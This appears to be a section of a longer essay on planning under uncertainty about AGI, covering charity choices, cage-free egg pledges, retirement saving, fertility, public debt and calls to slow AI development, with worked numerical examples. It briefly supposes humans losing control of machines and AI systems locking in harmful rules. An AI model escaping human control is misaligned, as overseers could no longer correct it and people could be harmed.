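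Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, liked the argument but doubted that people can identify such cases. Thornley would also have the donor choose a project that is uniquely best on at least one of her probabilities. Clifton considers this very weak support, because the same project may look terrible on the others. Thornley's example seems to refute the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified, but it gives little help with most real choices.

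Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, suggested that one act can be better than another to a degree. The donor's range of −20 to 40 for the AI research has a midpoint of 10, so his approach gives her a modest reason to fund it. Clifton objected that people can't say where such ranges begin and end.

The other essay in second place defended a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences you are clueless about and deciding by the rest. A doctor can then treat a patient because it is good for the patient, without knowing how it will affect the distant future. But bracketing is hard to apply to the distant future itself. DiGiovanni points out that bednets will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

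These replies would lead a donor to do different things. DiGiovanni thinks a donor who accepts bracketing should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. A donor who instead trusts her best guesses should look for projects that still seem good after she has considered as many remote possibilities as she can. She might also save her money until she knows more.

### What AGI adds

People were already clueless about the distant effects of their acts before computers existed, and the problem of how to divide up possible outcomes arises even with a shelf of books. AGI would add outcomes that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni lists the development of superintelligence, the settlement of space and possible dealings with other universes among the things people understand too poorly to trust their guesses about.

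AGI might also leave people less time to correct their mistakes. A government that is unsure whether a new tax will do more good than harm can introduce it, watch what happens and repeal it if necessary. It is still clueless about the tax's effects over the next thousand years, but it can limit the damage from a wrong guess. If AGI led to lock-in within a few years, the government might be unable to reverse a bad decision.

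This doesn't always make waiting less attractive. In the earlier example, the government should wait if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of learning how the policy would turn out. A faster transition would probably reduce that chance. But if the policy's good and bad results were both ten times as large, and the loss from waiting stayed at 10, a chance of just over 2 per cent would be enough.

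## How people plan for a time after AGI

Suppose a foundation can pay for a project that will produce a benefit worth 100 in fifteen years. The foundation thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of transforming society in any given year, if it hasn't done so already. At that hazard rate, the chance of getting through the fifteen years without a transformation is 0.47. If the transformation comes first, the project keeps a fraction *k* of its value. Its expected value is then

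100 × (0.47 + 0.53*k*),

which is 47 if the transformation wipes out the whole benefit (*k* = 0) and 63 if 30 per cent of it survives (*k* = 0.3).

The foundation could instead spend the money on a quick project that yields 60 in two years. A transformation probably won't come that soon, so this project is worth about 54 if *k* is 0 and 56 if *k* is 0.3. The foundation should therefore choose the quick project if *k* is below about 0.15 and the slow one if it is higher.

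*k* varies widely between projects. A scheme to train tax accountants probably has a *k* near 0, because AGI could do their work. A power station might have a *k* above 1, because AI systems need electricity, but not if somebody invents a much cheaper source. A database of every citizen's movements, set up to catch fraud, could have a negative *k*, because it would do great harm if a dictator inherited it.

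People who accept the full event horizon thesis can't estimate *k*, or even say whether it is positive, so they can't say whether the slow project beats the quick one. Szabo would presumably treat AGI as one more upheaval and estimate *k* from how projects survived earlier ones. Hanson would ask whether the project supplies something that will still be scarce. Someone who expects lock-in should think that *k* is near zero for most projects but very large, whether positive or negative, for the few that affect which values last.

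### Hens after the paradigm shift

Animal-welfare charities have argued about *k* more openly than almost anyone else, though they don't call it that. In 2025 one of them, Anima International, asked Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI, how advanced AI should affect its work. Vaintrob and West spent about three days on the question and called the result very shallow.

Vaintrob and West expect a "paradigm shift", perhaps a gradual one, after which the world will look extremely alien to people living now. They expect little to be the same by 2035. Most of what animal advocates do depends on companies, laws and markets that may not survive the shift. Vaintrob and West therefore recommend counting what a campaign achieves before the shift and giving roughly no weight to its later effects, unless there is a specific reason to think those effects will last.

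Vaintrob and West's main example is a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs. If a charity expects the company to keep this promise for ten years, it should count only the suffering prevented in those ten years. One evaluation of Anima's work in Poland assumed that such commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Their rough alternative, which allows for AI, gives nine. If a promise keeps a million hens out of cages for 37 years, it prevents 37 million hen-years in cages, but if it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming irrelevant each year, the expected total is about ten million.

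Vaintrob and West reject the common reply that the future could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs everything else. They aren't sure that trying to help would have good effects. For example, advocates might persuade AI companies to give their systems firm views about how farmers should treat hens. If animal farming was going to disappear anyway, those systems might preserve it in an improved form, and the hens would be worse off than if nobody had intervened.

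Vaintrob and West think advocates should look instead for bad rules that might become permanent. The US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which lets farmers earn money from animals even if nobody wants the meat. If AI systems enforced a rule like that indefinitely, farms might keep raising animals that nobody wants to eat. But Vaintrob and West knew of no concrete opportunity to prevent this, and didn't recommend spending much money on it yet.

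Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animal welfare, doubted that later effects deserve almost no weight. He listed six possible outcomes for 2050. In three of them the McDonald's promise is irrelevant, because there are no physical humans, food has changed completely, or people no longer want McDonald's. In the other three, McDonald's survives a radical transformation, AGI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or nobody builds it. Bollard didn't think the last three were obviously less likely than the first three.

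West answered that a 40 per cent rise in egg prices had already given companies enough of an excuse to abandon such promises, and that robots taking over the management would give them a better one. He added that if machines could run McDonald's without people, somebody would probably soon find a more profitable way to produce eggs than battery cages, and that it might be even crueller.

They disagree less than it seems. Two of Bollard's outcomes, the one like the internet and the one without AGI, involve no paradigm shift, so Vaintrob and West would count the promise in both. They disagree about *k* only in outcomes where McDonald's survives a transformation. Their other disagreement is about how likely a transformation is. Another commenter gave a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies, 15 per cent that people become software or something similar, 15 per cent that food changes completely,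 and 15 per cent that nobody builds AGI. By those figures, the promise has slightly more than a 15 per cent chance of mattering in 2050. If all six outcomes were equally likely, it would have a 50 per cent chance.

One reader thought that eating habits might last because most of the same people would still be alive ten years after a transformation, and longer lives could preserve old tastes for longer. But he also suggested that people might become so rich that they would buy cage-free eggs whatever they cost. McDonald's would then keep its promise, but the campaign behind it would have made no difference. A forecaster could therefore be right that McDonald's would use cage-free eggs and also right to set *k* at zero.

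### Whether there is a middle ground

Michael Dickens, who also writes about how to help animals, thinks many advocates are planning for an implausible future in which AI transforms society but factory farming carries on. He considers only two futures plausible. Either AI progress slows down, because it reaches a limit or people deliberately stop it, or superintelligence makes the future radically strange.

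To show how strange it might be, he quotes a comparison by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. In it, someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so five centuries seem to take five years. In the first year the state religion changes several times, but people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth year railways, telephones, cars and aeroplanes all appear.

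The comparison supports Dickens's point about the speed of change better than his point about farming. People in England ate eggs in all five of those years, and the battery cage, which arrived in the last one, made egg production cheaper and crueller without ending it. Dickens could reply that humans ran England throughout, and that AGI would change this. That is a better argument for his view, but it is Vinge's argument about the loss of old models.

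The middle ground could also be a transition to one of Dickens's two futures. If building new farms and factories takes a decade, hens may spend that decade in cages even though a superintelligence already exists. Dickens expects the transition to be short, but More's objections about construction and permits apply to it.

Dickens is more convincing when he criticises plans that contradict themselves. Some advocates expect AGI to solve the technical problems of growing meat without animals, but also expect the farm lobby to get the product banned, as it does now. He replies that an AGI able to solve those problems could also do the work of lobbyists and campaigners, so nobody should assume that the politics of 2026 will continue. He told a commenter that ordinary campaigning makes sense if AGI is far away or too unpredictable. He tentatively thinks the best thing animal advocates can do is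 campaign for a pause in AI development.

Some donors have already moved their money to projects that pay off sooner. One of them defended slower work in a short essay, where he said he thought few people put the chance that the world stays broadly recognisable for ten years below 10 per cent. A slow project can still be the better choice if it would do enough good in a recognisable world. At a 10 per cent chance, it would have to do ten times as much good as a quick project that was certain to succeed, or five times as much as one with an even chance.

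He also pointed out that slow projects were risky before anyone worried about AGI. Research on the welfare of wild animals needs steady funding, stable governments and policymakers who care about nature, every year. Suppose a project depends on five such conditions and each has a 97 per cent chance of lasting another year. The chance that all five last fifteen years is only 10 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent yearly chance of transformation by AI lowers it to about 5 per cent, so the other risks reduce the project's chances far more than AI does. Anyone who gives up slow projects because of AGI has reason to check whether they were a good idea even without it.

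### Saving for old age

OpenAI once warned its investors that it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported the warning when investors valued the company at $300 billion. OpenAI also advised its investors to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it might never make a profit.

The company has since made more ordinary arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder has held the same traditional kind of stock since October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, then owned a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation also has the right to receive many more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. That right is worth having only if shares and money still have value in 2040. OpenAI's lawyers didn't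 need to be sure of that, because the right costs the foundation little to hold, so it isn't a forecast.

Elon Musk went further in January 2026, when he told listeners to the podcast *Moonshots*, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", adding that it wouldn't matter. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* shows that he introduced this as a "side recommendation". *Elon Musk's Bold Prediction*, a summary of the episode, quotes him as saying that retirement saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true", a condition that headlines left out.

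Musk based his advice that saving for retirement is irrelevant on a forecast, not on the idea that the future is unknowable. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected AI to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and everyone eventually to have whatever they wanted. A month earlier, he had predicted on another podcast that money "disappears as a concept", according to Fortune's *Billionaire Elon Musk say that money will disappear in the future* (2025). He was therefore predicting in detail who will benefit from AI, which is much harder than predicting that machines will do most of the work.

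Other people who say that money won't matter after AGI mean only that saving it until then is a bad strategy. Governments might redistribute wealth, or humans might lose control of the machines, and in either case what a person saved beforehand would have little effect on what she had later. A researcher who studies the path to superhuman AI argues similarly in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*. If AGI goes well, he says, people will be so rich that a little extra money hardly matters, and if it goes badly they may be dead, so they should take the family trip to Italy now. He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one saved until after 2050.

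*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues the opposite. If labour's share of income falls towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, people will have to live on what they own.

The table compares spending a dollar today with saving it until 2050, for a worker who has no other savings. It assumes that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, so the last column is the second column divided by the third. Spending the dollar today is worth 1. All the figures are invented.

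| World in 2050 | What the saved dollar becomes | Her other income (today's = 1) | What saving is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI, and she has retired | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| AGI, and everyone shares the wealth | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| AGI, and the wealth goes to owners | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| She is dead, or has lost her savings | 0 | – | 0 |

Musk's advice is right in the second and fourth worlds, but a 17 per cent chance of the first world, or a 1 per cent chance of the third, is enough to justify saving the dollar. Following his advice would make sense only if she were nearly certain that AGI will come before she retires and that its owners will share the proceeds. The figure of 100 applies only to her first savings, because each further dollar would matter less once she had enough to live on.

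One reader of *Eleven Practical Ways* suggested that a person's investments when growth takes off might decide what share of the galaxy's resources she could command for millions of years, so she should invest her money instead of spending it on a holiday in Italy. The author replied that this requires an implausibly exact concentration of power. The rich would have to be strong enough to shut billions of people out forever, yet too weak to take the holdings of someone who had invested $7,500 instead of going on holiday. The reply seems right about the galaxy's resources, but it is less reassuring about ordinary living costs, because a worker without wages might need her savings for only a few years while governments decided what to do.

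*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes the compromise of saving a fixed percentage of what you would have saved in a normal world. Someone who would have saved 15 per cent of her pay might save 60 per cent of that, or 9 per cent of her pay. This rule is easy to follow, but if AGI doesn't come, she will retire on about 60 per cent of the money she needs. Saving for a future without AGI is a kind of insurance, and people usually insure a house for its full value even though it probably won't burn down.

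Many households don't face this choice, because they have little to save. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 per cent of American adults had saved enough to cover three months' expenses. *Eleven Practical Ways* recommends an emergency fund, which is useful next year whatever happens in 2050.

### Births and public debt

The economist Scott Sumner writes in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that he has no idea how AI will affect the number of children people have. In his middle scenario, nobody builds a superintelligence, but billions of robots do almost every job and most people live like billionaires. People might then have even fewer children because they have so many other amusements. Or they might have large families, because machines make raising children easier and most parents no longer have jobs to give their lives meaning.

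The range is very wide. In a rich country, women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep the population steady without immigration. At 1.4 children, each generation is about two-thirds as large as the one before, and after two generations the number of births has fallen by more than half. At 2.5 children, births grow by about 40 per cent over the same two generations. A government that faces this range can't tell whether it will have too many schools or too few.

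But experts didn't understand fertility very well before AI, so Szabo could fairly say that it was always unpredictable. Sumner writes that China's birth rate fell steeply before the one-child policy began in 1980, then rose, and returned to its 1980 level only in 1993. After the government ended the policy in 2015, births rose for two years and then fell sharply, though the state was by then encouraging people to have more children. The Chinese government claims to have prevented 400 million births. One demographer objected that this figure depends on the assumption that people would otherwise have kept having as many children as before, which didn't happen in similar countries.

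Beliefs about AGI could also change the birth rate before AGI arrives. *Eleven Practical Ways* advises people not to rush into having children, arguing that fertility medicine in the 2030s will make it routine for women to give birth in their forties. If that prediction is wrong, couples who follow the advice can't regain the fertile years they lost by waiting. Another writer thought AI might be a reason to have children later or sooner, depending on why you want them. Someone who hopes new genetic techniques will give them a healthier child might wait, while someone who fears never becoming a parent might hurry.

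Sumner applies the same uncertainty to government debt. Suppose a country's debt equals one year of its output and grows by 6 per cent a year while output grows by 4 per cent. After ten years the debt is 121 per cent of output. If output grows by 30 per cent a year instead, and interest rates somehow stay the same, the debt falls to 13 per cent of output over the same period. A finance minister could ignore the debt if they were sure either that growth would be explosive or that everyone would soon die.

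Sumner thinks governments shouldn't base their budgets on winning a lottery. This is good advice because a country that balances its budget and then becomes very rich has lost little, while one that borrows heavily and then grows at 4 per cent has to raise taxes or cut pensions. Even someone who thinks an ordinary future is unlikely should give it a lot of weight in a budget, because that is the future in which the budget matters.

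### Quick returns and reversible choices

A planner who can't estimate *k* can choose projects that produce results before *k* makes much difference. The quick project at the start of this section lost only a few points of value as *k* changed, while the slow one lost sixteen. Quick projects also let people see sooner whether their methods work.

But someone who insists on quick returns will turn down good projects. If the quick project returned 40 instead of 60, it would be worth about 36, and the slow one would be better even at *k* = 0. Some things also can't be hurried. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and if every medical school decided that AGI made this pointless and then AGI didn't come, patients in 2045 would suffer. Likewise, the donor who defended slow projects wanted to keep a little money going to research on wild animals because a field that loses all its researchers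 is hard to restart.

Another option is to make reversible choices. Suppose a council needs a school for thirty years and can either build one for 100 or rent one for 6 a year, 180 in total. If each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a transformation that would make the school useless, the council should expect to pay about 93 in rent, so renting is slightly cheaper. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected rent is about 135 and the council should build. (Both figures ignore interest.) Renting costs more if the school stays useful for the full thirty years, so whether the flexibility is worth the price again depends on how soon AGI might arrive.

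A council that rents a building passes the risk to its landlord but doesn't remove it. The landlord owns a building that AGI might make worthless, and if he has read the same forecasts, he will raise the rent. A whole country can't pass its risk to somebody else. Reversible choices, such as waiting, are useful only if people can still choose later.

### Plans for several futures

Governments and companies often test a plan against several scenarios and prefer one that works tolerably well in all of them. Suppose a ministry has a fixed budget for helping workers. Retraining them for new jobs is worth 100 if AI advances slowly and nothing if machines soon do all the work. A system that automatically pays people when wages fall is worth 20 in the slow case and 100 in the fast one. Splitting the money evenly is worth 60 in the slow case and 50 in the fast one.

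One standard rule is to work out how far each plan could fall short of the best plan for the world that arrives, then choose the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Retraining could fall short by as much as 100, the payment system by 80, and the split by 50. Under this rule, the ministry should choose the split, and it doesn't need to estimate how likely each case is.

If the ministry splits its funding, it certainly won't have the best plan. A minister willing to give odds would nearly always prefer to fund only one plan, retraining if she thought the chance of the fast case was below about 44 per cent and the payment system if she thought it was higher. The split makes sense if she doesn't trust any odds, or if a half-funded programme does more than half the good of a full one, as it often does.

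The rule's result also depends on which scenarios the planners thought of. Suppose an official adds a third, in which a dictator takes over and uses the payment system to cut off his opponents' income, and that in this scenario the payment system is worth −300, the split −150 and retraining 0. The largest shortfalls are now 100 for retraining, 300 for the payment system and 150 for the split, so the rule selects retraining. A plan may look robust only because nobody imagined the scenario in which it fails. This is why Vaintrob and West wanted a specific reason to think a campaign would do good across many transformed worlds, and why so few campaigns passed. Resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, needs fewer scenarios, but planners still have to decide which harms to prepare for.

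### Slowing down

All of these responses take the speed of AI progress as given. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the industry should "pace the frontier", and an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also urged a slower pace. A slower pace would let planners learn more between big changes. Suppose a regulator needs six months to test a new AI system. If companies release a better one every two months, three more will have appeared by the time the regulator finishes, but if they release one a year, it will have six months to act on what it found before the next release.

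When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

In the foundation's calculation, slowing AI enough to halve the yearly chance of transformation would raise the slow project's value at *k* = 0 from 47 to 69. But a transformation might be good. Suppose AGI would lead to medicines that save a million lives a year. Delaying it by two years would then mean two million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 4,000. I think most people who take the danger seriously would say that careful use of two extra years would lower it by much more than that. But someone who accepts the full event horizon thesis can't claim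 that delay, or any other precaution against superintelligence, would lower the risk enough to be worth it.

Delay could raise the risk if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not. If a company three months ahead of its rivals stops alone, it can delay AGI by three months at most before another developer takes the lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would not slow down alone. He also reported that its central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if that failed.

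Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 the two companies each published a paper calling for a global slowdown, and in the same fortnight each released a new flagship model and filed to sell shares. Critics can reasonably wonder how much the companies mean it. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, just as a fishing crew can support a quota and keep fishing until there is one. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would behave the same way, so its call for a slowdown is weak evidence that it would accept one.

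An agreement that covered everyone would need inspectors, and governments would need the power to punish companies that broke it. Cowen's worry about giving the state more power applies here, and people who fear a permanent dictatorship have particular reason to share it. A slowdown might also make it harder to predict when AGI will arrive, because the date would depend partly on whether governments kept their promises to one another.
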